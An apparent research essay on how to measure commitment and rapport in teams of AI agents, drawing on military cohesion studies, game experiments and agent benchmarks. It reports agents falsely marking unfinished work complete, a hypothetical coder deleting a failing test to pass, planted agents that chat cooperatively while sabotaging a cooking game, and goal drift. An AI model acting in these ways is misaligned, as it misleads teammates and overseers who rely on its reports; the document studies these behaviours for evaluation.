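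The study did produce some evidence about whether people can distinguish task cohesion from social cohesion. After each of 18 clips, the cadets also filled in a ten-statement version of the Group Environment Questionnaire. The published model of the questionnaire's structure didn't fit their answers for any clip. One task statement, about being united in trying to reach performance goals, overlapped heavily with the social statements. After the researchers dropped it and three others, the remaining task and social statements formed separate groups for 17 of the 18 clips.

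In the clips of cohesive teams, however, the new social statements correlated more strongly with the older questionnaire's task statements (.40) than with its social statements (.35). Two measures of social cohesion should correlate more strongly with each other than with a measure of task cohesion. Neubauer and colleagues call this a major concern and suspect that both social scales may be inadequate.

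The problem could be the study rather than the statements. The cadets answered so many questions that they may have stopped paying attention, and nearly a quarter of them rated the uncohesive teams at least as highly as the cohesive ones. The robots were also fictional characters written for entertainment. All the answers came from people, so the study shows at most how people see a team that includes machines, not what a machine could report about its own team.

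### Asking the agents

An evaluator can give the Group Environment Questionnaire to a language model, and the model will choose a number from 1 to 9, but it is much less clear what the number would mean. The questionnaire's designers assumed that members experience their group's social life and form beliefs about it. The older Norwegian athletes had been on their current teams for six years on average, while an AI agent can answer after exchanging a few messages or none. Its answer may depend more on its training and instructions than on anything that happened in the team.

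Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025), in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?*, interviewed agents before and after they worked together. The teams answered multiple-choice questions that tested common sense, multi-step reasoning, understanding of social situations and recognition of hate speech. In flat teams of three, five or seven agents, each agent answered separately, read the others' answers and revised its own, and then the team took a majority vote. In hierarchical teams, a leader instructed the others and made the final decision.

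The agents ran on four small open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These models are far less capable than the ones companies now use for demanding agent work, so the results may not apply to stronger agents.

Before the task, each agent described the team's goal and its own role. On a scale of 1 to 5, it then rated its confidence in itself, in its team and in the team's ability to combine different perspectives. Afterwards, it rated how well the team had done, how much it and its teammates had contributed, how well they had understood each other, and whether it could have reached the same solutions alone.

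The ratings were lower after the task than before it in every kind of team. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that the agents had been overconfident. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the questions before and after the task were different. For example, an agent first rated how confident it was about carrying out its role, and afterwards how well it had contributed. A person might well answer 5 to the first and 4 to the second without having been overconfident. A better test would compare each agent's confidence with how often its team was right.

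Agents in hierarchical teams expressed more confidence in their team beforehand than agents in flat teams did, and afterwards they rated their teammates' contributions and the team's mutual understanding more highly. Yet the flat teams were more accurate, by 5.26 percentage points on average, so choosing a structure based on the agents' answers would have meant choosing the less accurate one.

None of the interview questions covered liking a teammate or sticking to the goal under pressure. The study therefore shows that agents' ratings of their team can be misleading, but it doesn't show whether agents would distinguish commitment to the goal from liking their teammates if asked about both.

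Checking whether teammates agree solves the problem less well for AI agents than for athletes. If five athletes independently say that their team is united, each is drawing on their own view of the same season. Five copies of one model may give the same answer just because they are copies, so their index of agreement could be nearly perfect even if they had barely worked together.

Studies of individual models also give reason to doubt ratings of broad traits. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks. Training a model to follow instructions made its answers more stable and closer in pattern to human answers, but the answers did not reliably predict behaviour. Giving a model a persona changed its description of itself as intended, but had little or no consistent effect on what it did.

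However, models can sometimes describe their own behaviour accurately. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a particular behaviour, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code, without including any description of it. The models could still describe the behaviour. For example, one that had learned to write insecure code stated that its code was insecure.

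These results are compatible, since a model could know that it writes insecure code and still give meaningless answers about how agreeable it is. They suggest that evaluators should ask agents about specific conduct. "Would you delete a failing test to finish on time?" is a better question for the second coder than "How committed are you to your team?", because an evaluator can give the coder a failing test and see what it does. Statements about "our team" are also easier to check than statements about "I". An evaluator can tell from the message log whether the agents shared a goal, but not whether an agent enjoys its teammates' company.

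### Asking a judge model

Instead of asking the agents for their opinions, evaluators can have someone else read their conversations. The reader is often a *judge model*, a language model that scores the conversations or work of other models. Like the West Point cadets, it rates teams it has only observed.

Muralidharan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o score each conversation from 1 to 5 on how well the agents understood each other, how well they coordinated, how strong their reasoning was and how clear the conversation was. GPT-4o also gave a fifth score for its confidence in the team's final answer.

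To check the judge, the researchers compared its scores with those of human experts on 150 conversations. The experts did not agree much with each other, even after discussing the scoring criteria. They gave the same score 33% of the time and came within a point 58.3% of the time. Two people who picked scores evenly at random would match 20% of the time and come within a point 52% of the time.

The judge's scores had a rank correlation of .42 with the experts' average scores. If 200 conversations followed this pattern, about 64 of the judge's top 100 would also be in the experts' top 100. The correlation may understate how well the judge scores conversations, because the experts' scores are unreliable, which limits how closely any judge can match them. For the same reason, a high correlation might not have proved much.

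The researchers then had GPT-4o score 2,500 conversations. It rated flat teams above hierarchical teams on all five questions, and the flat teams were also more accurate. On this comparison, GPT-4o's ratings matched accuracy better than the agents' own ratings did.

GPT-4o did worse when comparing teams with and without personas. In some teams, the researchers told each agent its age, gender, ethnicity and type of job, for example that it was a white man aged 18 to 24 with a blue-collar job. In flat teams, these personas lowered accuracy by an average of 1.35 percentage points. Yet GPT-4o gave the flat teams with personas higher scores on all five questions, including the one about its confidence in the final answer.

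Muralidharan and colleagues take this as a sign that diversity can improve how a team works together even when it doesn't improve the results. That is possible, since a good discussion can end in a wrong answer, but it can't explain why the judge's confidence in the answers rose. A simpler explanation is that agents with personas wrote livelier or more varied messages, and GPT-4o gave those messages higher scores for their style. GPT-4o may also have based all five scores on one overall judgment of each conversation, which would explain why they rose together.

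The loss of accuracy may not have had much to do with teamwork either. When the researchers gave a full persona to a single agent working alone, its accuracy fell by 0.91 points on average, though the effect varied widely. The 1.35-point loss for teams is also an average, and personas helped some teams and hurt others depending on the task and the size of the team. The loss shows that a judge's approval and a team's accuracy can move in opposite directions, but it is too small and uneven to show that personas are bad for agent teams.

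A judge that confuses style with substance would be especially harmful for measuring goal commitment and rapport, because warm messages could raise both scores. Evaluators can test for this by editing transcripts. They could take the log of the invoicing team that was both committed and warm and delete every thank-you and compliment, leaving the work unchanged. A good judge would give the edited log a lower rapport score and about the same commitment score. In a second copy, they could keep the compliments but have the second coder delete a test instead of making the repair. The commitment score should then fall, while the rapport score stays about the same. If both scores fall each time, the judge isn't measuring commitment and rapport separately.

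## What do social bonds do for human teams, and which of it can AI agents have?

Evaluators should measure rapport only if something useful depends on it. In human teams, bonds between members may keep people in the group, make them work harder and help them trust each other. Each benefit depends on some condition, such as being able to feel fear or remember a colleague. Where AI agents don't meet the condition, they either lose the benefit or have to get it another way.

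### Staying with the group

People in danger tend to scatter. ACOUP's *Collections* (2026), a series of essays on military history, describes cohesion as conditioning that changes this reaction, so that frightened soldiers move towards their group. This new reaction has to be emotional, because terrified people don't reason well.

This benefit depends on a member being afraid and able to leave. An AI agent usually can't leave, since the controlling program decides when it runs, and it has no body to protect. It can still stop trying, for example by reporting an unfinished job as done, but that is a failure of goal commitment, and there is no obvious reason friendship would prevent it.

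Bonds may also stop people from resigning. In the 1980s the US Army tried keeping the same soldiers together in a programme called COHORT. *Social Processes*, a National Academies review of research on group performance, reports signs of better attitudes and retention in these units, but the studies had not linked the programme to performance. AI agents don't resign, although an operator may replace one model with another.

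Even soldiers may not keep fighting mainly for each other. *Why soldiers stick together in battle* (Swedish Defence University, 2025) describes Daniel Smith's fieldwork at the front during Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive. He concluded that soldiers fought mostly to remain the people they were and wanted to be, and only secondarily out of loyalty to the group. That conflicts with what American soldiers said in Iraq, which was that they fought for their buddies. AI agents have no home life to defend either.

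### Working harder for friends

Someone who would rather go home may stay late to help a friend. To do so, they must have interests of their own and care enough about the friend to sacrifice some of those interests. AI agents usually have no wages or free time to protect. The second coder in the invoicing team, for example, gains nothing by doing less work.

Friendship can also keep a tired person going. An agent's work may get worse during a long job as its conversation history grows, but encouragement from a teammate doesn't fix this because it only adds to the history.

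Designers can replace part of the benefit of social bonds by giving every agent the same goal, but members who share a goal may still hold back if they doubt each other.

### Expecting others to do their part

An aircraft can't take off until the slowest member of the ground crew has finished. For *Measuring "Group Cohesion" to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, Simon Gächter and two colleagues turned this kind of problem into a weak-link game. Four players each choose an effort from 1 to 5 without consulting each other. Each then receives

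points = 190 − 50 × own effort + 60 × lowest effort in the group

The highest and lowest efforts show the dilemma:

| | Lowest effort in the group is 1 | Lowest effort in the group is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| You choose 1 | 200 points | Impossible |
| You choose 5 | 0 points | 240 points |

Everyone does better if all four players choose 5 than if all choose 1. But compared with choosing 1, choosing 5 gains you only 40 points if the other three also choose 5, and loses you 200 if even one of them chooses 1. If those are the only two possibilities, 5 is the better choice when the chance that all three others choose it is above five in six.

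If the others decide independently, you would need to be about 94% sure that each of them will choose 5 before choosing it yourself. If you were only 90% sure of each, the chance of all three choosing 5 would be about 73%, and choosing 5 would earn you an average of 175 points, less than the 200 you could get safely. A completely selfish player who was 95% sure of each teammate should choose 5, so affection isn't necessary.

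Gächter and colleagues recruited 260 students, who arrived in groups of four with people they knew. They kept 47 of these groups together and split up the rest to form 18 groups of non-friends. After eight rounds of the game, each player rated how close they felt to each of the others in their group, from 1 to 7. The group's score was the average of each member's lowest rating.

By the last round, the lowest effort was 1 in 16 of the 18 groups of non-friends. Closer groups usually did better. The researchers' statistical model, which also includes a repeat of the experiment with 276 new students, predicts that a group with the lowest possible closeness has about a 93% chance of ending at effort 1, compared with less than 12% for a group with the highest. The second figure is partly an extrapolation, since no group in the first experiment scored above 5.5 for closeness.

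Closeness had much less effect on how well members matched each other's efforts. By the end, players in both close and distant groups wasted little effort above their group's minimum, though the distant groups had coordinated on the worst outcome.

In the repeat experiment, players also guessed their group's lowest effort in each round, and later divided money with another member as a test of generosity. Expectations alone accounted for about 56% of the link between closeness and effort. Generosity accounted for another 27%, but only because more generous groups also expected more effort from each other. Neither accounted for the remaining 17%.

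The researchers call this breakdown tentative and their results correlational. Players also made each guess just after choosing their own effort, so some may have picked a guess that justified their choice. Still, the results suggest that friends did better mainly because they expected more of each other.

In another version of the game, the experimenters gave strangers a common interest by promising to pool each group's points and share them equally. The average lowest effort rose from close to 1 to 2.73, still far below 5. When there was only a 50% chance of sharing, the average was barely above 1. Giving AI agents a common goal may likewise help but not be enough.

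Expectations could carry over to agents because an expectation can rest on evidence rather than affection. Even without liking the coders, the planner in the invoicing team might promise the wholesaler delivery by Friday because both coders have met every earlier deadline, or because the controlling program rejects any code that fails its tests.

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open models play a similar game. Ten players each chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the group's lowest effort, minus their own effort. People who play such games typically drift down to an average effort of 3 or 4. The models came close to the best outcome 64% of the time.

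They did so only 2.4% of the time in a game about contributing to a common fund, and 0.5% of the time in one about sparing a shared resource. In both games, selfish players do better by contributing less or taking more, whatever they expect from the others. So the models did well when confidence in others was enough, but badly when cooperation required a sacrifice. They may also have learned the textbook answer to the weak-link game from their training data. Each simulation tested only one model, so the players were copies of each other.

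In Kumar and colleagues' six games, agents came slightly closer to the best outcome when prompts made them reason about the other players' thinking. A general instruction to reason step by step had no clear effect. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result, in which models coordinated better after predicting the other player's move. Both results fit the idea that expectations about other players matter.

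### Teams without a history

Friends have usually learned what to expect from each other over months or years. An agent may start every run with an empty conversation history, and it then has no information about teammates from earlier runs unless someone saved that information and gave it back.

People can sometimes manage without a shared past too. Ben-Shalom, Lehrer and Ben-Ari (2005), in *Cohesion during military operations*, observed Israeli "instant units", which commanders had assembled for short operations from soldiers with no common background. The researchers saw no loss of fighting power. They point to "swift trust", which people give each other from the start, before anyone has earned it. However, these soldiers belonged to the same military, so they already knew something of each other's methods.

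Copies of the same model may have another basis for trust. An agent that knows its teammates are copies could reason that they will probably make the same choice it does. In the weak-link game, that would be a good reason for it to choose the highest effort. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that information about similarity can lead agents to cooperate in games where they typically don't. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found that telling models they were playing against themselves changed how much they cooperated, and warn that the effect could be to raise or lower cooperation.

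Among Gächter's students, groups whose members were similar in things like age, nationality and political views did better, but similarity predicted nothing extra once the researchers accounted for closeness.

Being copies of one another can also give agents false confidence. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a game for two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or off as a signal without losing points, but the two have never agreed what the light means. She can instead give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Removing the wall is the sensible choice, since it guarantees a net 5 points.

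OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Alice, removed the wall about 75% of the time. When Hayler and colleagues told it that Bob was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. Bob could then learn nothing from the light, and guessing would earn zero points on average. The agents behaved as though copies must share an understanding of the light, but the copies didn't share one. More capable models don't reliably avoid the problem, since the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

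Similarity doesn't help when teammates need to do different things. Two identical agents driving towards each other in a narrow tunnel may both reverse to let the other pass, and then both drive forward again.

### Drills instead of friendship

Trust among professional soldiers depends less on friendship. The sociologist Anthony King observed trainee Royal Marines officers in 2003 and 2004 for *The Word of Command* (2006). He argues that soldiers' cohesion comes mainly from training, drills and communication, and that friendship tends to grow out of doing the job well.

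In one drill, thirty trainees walked through a wood in a line about 200 yards long, and each silently pointed out to the next the meeting point that soldiers would fall back to if a mission went wrong. The instructors made everyone point to exactly the same spot, because if the trainees had pointed to wherever they were standing, the first and last could have had meeting points 200 yards apart.

Spoken commands were just as precise. "Final position" meant that one half of a small unit should stay where it was and keep firing until the other half had attacked. During an assault in Iraq in 2003, marines who were not taking part heard a corporal use the familiar commands, and later told King that this had given them confidence. The commands gave them evidence that others were doing their part, which players in the weak-link game also need.

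King's best example of cohesion without friendship is a group whose machine-gunners and anti-tank soldiers had a large brawl aboard HMS Ocean shortly before the operation in Iraq. When Iraqi forces later ambushed them, the anti-tank soldiers brought ammunition to the machine-gunners, who operated the anti-tank missiles when necessary.

The brawl doesn't show that bonds are unnecessary. The marines had trained together, and people who brawl on a ship may still care about each other. King accepts that informal bonding matters and that soldiers need to know each other personally. He also didn't compare units with the same training but different levels of friendship.

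Guy Siebold, who debated King in 2007, thinks cohesion consists of members' relationships. His complaint that task cohesion is part of performance also applies to King's account, because King (2021) explains in *Broadening the Perspective on Military Cohesion?* that his later work used "cohesion" to mean combat performance. Training may well explain why soldiers perform well, but calling their performance "cohesion" adds nothing to the explanation.

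In *Broadening the Perspective on Military Cohesion*, Käihkö (2018) objects that King and Siebold discussed only small units in modern Western armies, whereas most armed groups have been non-Western, non-state or pre-modern. Käihkö and Haldén (2020) add in *Full-Spectrum Social Science for a Broader View on Cohesion* that cohesion in small units depends on the organisations and states behind them. King replies that he did consider the wider context, including how mass armies used patriotism to compensate for poor training. In *Toward Strategic Cohesion*, Käihkö (2021) still criticises King for defining cohesion as performance in combat.

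Käihkö's point about context seems right, and it applies to agents too. A developer trains the model, an operator writes the instructions, and a controlling program determines which agents can send messages to which. The same agents might work together well under one program and badly under another, so a teamwork score measures the whole arrangement and not just the agents.

Shared protocols and prompts are a partial equivalent of drills. Hayler and colleagues gave agents written general principles for coordinating with unfamiliar partners. In the cat and dog game, agents with these principles consistently chose to remove the wall and got their guaranteed 5 points, even when they ran on different models. They didn't need a shared history or any liking for each other to coordinate.

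Soldiers repeat a drill until they can do it under fire, and the Marines reject trainees who can't. But an agent reads its prompt afresh in each run, along with many other messages that may lead it to act differently. Training a model to follow a protocol would be closer to a drill than describing the protocol in a prompt.

King also stresses that soldiers must know that everyone else has understood the plan. After giving orders, a commander questions some soldiers about the plan in front of the others. A shared prompt can have the same effect only if each agent also learns that its teammates have received it.

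### Speaking up and sharing information

People often keep quiet about a mistake because they fear embarrassment or punishment, and they may find it easier to speak up among friends. But the National Academies review warns that close groups may reject useful dissent and ignore bad news, a problem known as groupthink.

AI agents have no careers to lose, so they don't need social bonds to feel safe being honest. They may still withhold information because of sycophancy, or because they haven't been instructed to share it.

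A procedure could help with both problems. The controlling program could require the reviewer in the invoicing team to name the weakest part of each change before approving it. The Marines also use procedures for disagreement. Marines may ask questions about their orders, but if an argument starts, the commander pauses and hears the objection in private. This keeps the plan clear, but the other Marines may never hear a good objection.

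### Wellbeing and shared success

The study of Russian work groups suggested that friendly colleagues can make work more bearable even if they don't make it more productive. The National Academies review describes a panel of officers and scholars who accepted as fact that cohesion helps prevent psychological breakdown in battle, although the review itself calls the evidence for cohesion's benefits weak.

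Friendly teammates can protect each other's wellbeing only if they can suffer. Nobody has established that AI agents have wellbeing to protect, so evaluators can't yet count this benefit as a reason to want rapport between them.

Success can also bring people closer, as the earlier studies of cohesion over time found, but it doesn't always. Gächter and colleagues had 43 groups rate their closeness a week before playing the weak-link game and again afterwards. Groups that did well did not become measurably closer. Perhaps eight rounds on a computer are too few to change how close people feel.

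Failure can damage a social bond. King retells a British paratrooper's story from the Falklands War about a friend who stood up during a battle to put on waterproof trousers, giving away their position. This embarrassed the paratrooper, and their friendship never recovered.

Success or failure has a lasting effect only if members remember it. Agents can remember it within a run, because messages about passing tests stay in their conversation history, but nothing carries over to the next run unless someone saves it. A saved note that the second coder promised to fix refunds, and did, would give the planner a reason to rely on that coder again, even if it didn't make the planner any fonder of the coder.

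### Social patterns without the needs behind them

Language models learn from human writing, so agents could lack a need and still show the behaviour that people use to meet it. Much of the reasoning above assumes they would not. Novels and online forums are full of people who work late for their friends, forgive their mistakes or lie to protect them, and a model could learn these patterns without being tired, lonely or afraid.

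Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups of models reproduced human-like biases in coordination and sometimes exaggerated them. Models' willingness to cooperate also depends heavily on how a researcher describes the situation. If a prompt told the invoicing agents that they were old friends, they might help each other more, but the reviewer might also go easier on the coder who deleted the failing test.

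## How can an AI agent's commitment to a shared goal be measured?

Long before language models existed, philosophers and computer scientists tried to define commitment to a shared goal among people or programs. Their definitions don't require members to like each other, so they suit AI agents well. An evaluator can also use them to decide what behaviour to look for in a team's messages and files.

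### Commitment without liking

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with an example of two drivers. Suppose Ben is following Ann's car until he recognises the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. The arrangement can still fail, because nothing in it stops Ann from speeding away if she realises that she doesn't know where Ben lives. Even if both drivers are considerate, Ann may see Ben pull over with engine trouble, conclude that he now knows the way, and drive on without him.

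To rule this out, Levesque and colleagues define a *joint persistent goal*. The definition relies on mutual belief, which means that each member believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. Two members have a joint persistent goal when:

- they mutually believe that they haven't reached the goal yet
- they mutually believe that both of them want to reach it
- until they mutually believe that they have reached the goal, that it is impossible or that the reason for it has gone, each of them either still wants to reach it or has privately found out that it is finished or hopeless and wants the other to know (and they mutually believe this about each other)

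The last condition creates a duty to report. When Ben recognises his street, he has to signal to Ann before he turns off. Ann also can't stop leading merely because she suspects that Ben has stopped following.

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) applied the idea to software pilots that flew simulated helicopters for military training. The early pilots had no general rules for teamwork, and their teamwork sometimes failed badly. In one run, a scout crashed into a hillside and the other helicopters waited indefinitely for its report. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who then planned a needless detour around it.

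Tambe gave later pilots about 300 general rules, based largely on joint persistent goals. Under his version, a member who learns that the team's task is complete, impossible or irrelevant must tell the others. A crashed scout can't report anything, so the pilots also monitored whether teammates were still doing their jobs and could reassign a job that nobody was doing.

The philosopher Michael Bratman took a different approach, based on how people plan. In 1992 he described *shared cooperative activity*. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features: the partners respond to each other's actions and intentions, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other's part in it. Boragno (2012), in *Intentions and Cooperative Activity*, notes that Bratman also excludes certain kinds of coercion.

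The partners' plans must fit together too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes two people who both intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. They don't yet share an intention to paint it. They don't need identical plans, but they must intend to find plans that both can carry out.

Supporting a partner doesn't require affection, as Bratman (2022) explains in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*. Someone who intends to travel to Boston with a companion, and sees that the companion can't manage the luggage, has a reason to help, because otherwise the joint trip may not happen. The two can have different reasons for going. Bratman also imagines a string quartet of Ayn Rand readers who insist that they have no obligations to each other. They can still play well together, because each intends that they play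 the piece and adjusts to the others.

Accounts of commitment to a shared goal differ on when a partner may stop pursuing it. In Bratman's account, each person's intention normally lasts only as long as the other's. Levesque and colleagues require members to continue until they agree about the state of the goal. The second rule seems safer for AI agents, since a teammate that sends no messages may have given up or may just be busy.

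### A subtask dropped in silence

Suppose the invoicing program's two coders are working without the planner and reviewer. Halfway through, the second coder, which promised to write the refund function, finds that it can't access exchange rates and concludes that it can't do refunds in foreign currency. It sends no message and spends the rest of the run tidying the comments in its code. The first coder still expects the function and writes code that depends on it. The program crashes the first time a customer in Japan requests a refund.

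Levesque and colleagues assume that a rational agent has to abandon a goal it believes is impossible, so the second coder was not wrong to give up. Both coders knew at the start that the program was unfinished, and both were working to finish it. But the second coder failed the condition that lasts until both members know the goal's status, because it had stopped pursuing the goal and wasn't trying to tell the first coder. A message such as "No exchange rates, can't do foreign refunds" would have satisfied the condition. If the first coder had access to the rates, the message might also have allowed them to finish the program.

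In Bratman's terms, the silence prevents the partners from responding to each other, because the first coder can't adapt to a change it doesn't know about. If the second coder could have written the function but preferred to tidy comments, it would also have lacked commitment to the joint activity.

The definition of a joint persistent goal covers the whole period until both members know the outcome, so strictly speaking the two coders never had one, even while both were working hard. An evaluator who checked on them early in the run would have seen nothing wrong. Levesque and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers no way to recognise true commitment. An evaluator can at best create situations in which committed and uncommitted agents would probably behave differently, and observe what the agents do.

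### Four behaviours to count

The two theories suggest four behaviours that an evaluator could count. Each can also be missing for reasons that have nothing to do with commitment:

| Behaviour | What to count | What else could explain a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping promises | Specific promises that the finished work fulfils | The agent tried and wasn't able to do it |
| Persisting despite a tempting side goal | Work on the shared goal, compared with runs that have no side goal | The agent does the job badly even without temptation |
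| Telling partners about failure | Known failures that the agent reports to those who depend on it | The agent didn't notice the failure or couldn't send a message |
| Covering for a stalled partner | Stalled subtasks that the agent takes over or helps with | The agent didn't see the problem or can't do that subtask |

Researchers can often use the log to tell a lack of skill from a lack of commitment, since it shows whether an agent tried, as in the six failed attempts at refunds, or didn't, as when the second coder never opened the file. Testing each agent alone on the same subtask also helps, because a broken promise is weak evidence about an agent's commitment if the agent couldn't have kept it.

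Telling partners about failures depends least on skill, since an agent that can't correct a rounding error can still report it. But the evaluator should count only failures that the agent had a chance to notice, such as those that produced an error message in its own test results. A run with no such failures should get no score for reporting, rather than a perfect one.

Covering for a partner is harder to interpret. Levesque and colleagues predict that an agent that has finished its part and sees its partner struggling will want to redo its part if that helps the whole job succeed. But an agent that takes over work from a partner that is managing well is getting in the way. An agent might also help only certain partners, which would look more like rapport than commitment, since a committed agent should help whichever teammate is delaying the goal.

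### Promises between coding agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can work together without a fixed procedure. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents had to add different features to the same code, and each could see only the description of its own feature. The features were compatible, but the researchers' own solutions conflicted in 77.3% of the tasks, so the agents usually had to agree on who would change what.

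The agents worked in separate copies of the code and could message each other at any time. Each could take up to 100 actions. A program then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. The pair succeeded only if the merged code passed every test.

Pairs that ran on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were leading models in 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time. A single agent that had to add both features succeeded about twice as often, so the agents' programming ability can't explain most of the difference, though the single agent had the advantage of seeing both descriptions and all the changes. Success also fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four on a smaller set of 46 tasks.

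To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read through 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

- In 42%, one agent had clearly explained its work, but the other acted as if that work didn't exist.
- In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, or the pair's agreement was too vague to check.
- In 26%, the agents communicated badly, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

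In one of the runs with a broken promise, an agent told its partner that it would add a check at lines 100–104, to run before anything else in a function. It later reported the work as complete, with a checkmark, but the merged code didn't contain the check. The partner had relied on the report because it couldn't see the other agent's copy of the code.

This agent did badly on two of the four measures because it broke its promise and gave its partner a false report. The reason it did so is less clear. It may have confused planning the change with making it, which would be a failure to track its work rather than a lack of commitment. The 32% also represents only 16 runs, all of them failures. To know how reliably agents keep their promises, an evaluator would also have to count the promises they kept, including those in successful runs.

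Pairs of agents that could talk to each other did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't, even though agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. With most of the models, talking did make the agents' changes less likely to conflict. But one pair carefully agreed on which lines each would edit, then failed because they had never discussed which values their code should use.

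The more successful agents made specific commitments, such as naming the exact lines they would change. Khatua and colleagues recommend that agents also send each other something to check, such as the first line of a new function, which shows what inputs it takes. This would also help evaluators, because a program can check whether the promised function exists, while a vague commitment like "I'll handle refunds" is hard to score.

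### Friendly words and unhelpful actions

In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) had teams of agents play a four-player version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players prepare food together under time pressure. They gave one member of a team hidden instructions to misbehave, so they knew exactly which agent was at fault and how. None of the agents in *CooperBench* had instructions to break promises.

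Each game lasted 180 seconds, and the team tried to serve as many onion and tomato soups as possible. Player 1 fetched onions and Player 2 fetched tomatoes. Player 3 sliced the vegetables and took them to the pots, and Player 4 cooked and served. All four ran on GPT-5.4 mini. The model chose where a player went next in one request and wrote that player's chat messages in another, so a player's messages could easily contradict its actions.

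The misbehaving agent was always Player 2, and it came in three varieties:

- The *Reneger* agreed to do its job in the chat, then did a different player's job.
- The *Misallocator* did its own job but kept taking over other players' work too. If anyone objected, it said it was helping the team go faster.
- The *Disruptor* stuck to its job and spoke cooperatively, but left ingredients on random empty tables instead of where the next player needed them.

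Heo and colleagues ran 30 games for every combination of three kitchens, four versions of Player 2 (including an honest one) and two sets of instructions for its teammates. That made 720 games. Under the milder instructions, which asked players to point out problems without necessarily blaming anyone, the averages across the three kitchens were:

| Player 2 | Soups served | Actions before a teammate mentioned a problem | Games in which a teammate blamed Player 2 | Games in which one message both blamed Player 2 and described the problem |
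|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| Reneger | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% |

The Disruptor did the most damage and its teammates took longest to notice it, yet they ended up blaming it most often. They usually couldn't identify what it was doing wrong. In 64 of the 90 games with a Disruptor, players repeated the same request without adding anything new. For example, they kept asking for a tomato slice that was missing because Player 2 had misplaced an ingredient several steps earlier.

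Teams recovered best from the Reneger. They served soups faster after they noticed the problem, whereas teams with a Disruptor showed no clear improvement. Player 2's hidden instructions never changed, so any recovery had to come from the other players. In games with a Reneger, 48.3% of the corrective messages were from players who changed their own plans to cover for it, which worked even though the Reneger was at fault.

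Heo and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on naming the culprit and describing the problem in the same message. That is plausible in a fast game, where a vague complaint wastes time. But the evidence comes mainly from comparing three kinds of misbehaviour, and the Disruptor's may be harder to recover from. A better test would require some teams to put the name and the description in one message and others to send them separately.

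The Disruptor is the clearest example of friendly talk without commitment to the goal. Its instructions for chat messages were the same as an honest player's, so an evaluator who read only the chat would have had little reason to score its rapport lower. Yet teams with a Disruptor served over a third fewer soups than honest teams. The experimenters designed the agent to behave this way, so the study shows that an agent can be friendly without being committed to the goal, but not how often this happens when nobody designs it to.

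The three varieties also show where the four measures could go wrong. Counting broken promises would identify the Reneger, but the Misallocator might score high on covering for teammates unless the evaluator checks whether they needed help. The Disruptor would be hardest to detect, because it did its own job and didn't contradict what it said in the chat.

A comparison with honest players would reveal it. Honest players put ingredients on unhelpful tables in about 2% of the relevant steps, while the Disruptor did so in about 30%. Both ran on the same model, so the difference came from the hidden instructions rather than a lack of ability.

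### The price of suspicion

The stricter instructions told players to describe each problem, name whoever was responsible and give that player an order. In teams with an honest Player 2, this reduced the average from 8.0 soups to 5.0. Judging by the chat logs, players seem to have begun blaming teammates for ordinary delays. Each accusation took two players away from cooking, because one had to write it and the other had to respond.

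Suspicion had more mixed effects on teams with a bad member. Teams with a Disruptor improved from 2.7 soups to 4.8, and those with a Misallocator from 5.0 to 6.5. Teams with a Reneger barely changed, going from 6.7 to 6.5. The stricter instructions also listed all three kinds of misbehaviour as possible causes of trouble, so players who had to work out for themselves what to look for might have gained less.

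The improvement with the Disruptor is also less certain. Under the milder instructions, teams with a Disruptor averaged 2.7 soups in this comparison but 4.7 across the three kitchens, and Heo and colleagues don't explain the difference. If 4.7 is the better estimate, suspicion barely helped. The harm to honest teams doesn't depend on which average is right, since a fall from 7.4 soups to 5.0 would still be a loss of about 32%.

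Evaluators should therefore measure commitment without making the agents police each other. They can read the logs after the run or have a program compare the agents' promises with their changes to the files. If the reviewer in the invoicing team had to accuse someone whenever a test failed, the evaluation itself might lower the team's score.

### Temptation and drift

The remaining measure is whether an agent keeps to its goal when something else competes with it. Researchers study this as *goal drift*, an agent's gradual departure from its original goal. *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which an agent's assigned goal and a competing goal required incompatible actions, so every action showed which goal the agent was following. The researchers compared each agent with its own behaviour when nothing competed with its goal, so that they would not mistake a lack of skill for drift.

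The runs were up to 100,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), roughly the length of a novel. All the agents drifted more when the job required them to adapt over a long period and when they were pressured to change goals. Drift also seemed to grow because agents with a long history became more likely to copy patterns from earlier in it. An agent that has spent hours on a side job may therefore continue with it out of something closer to habit than preference.

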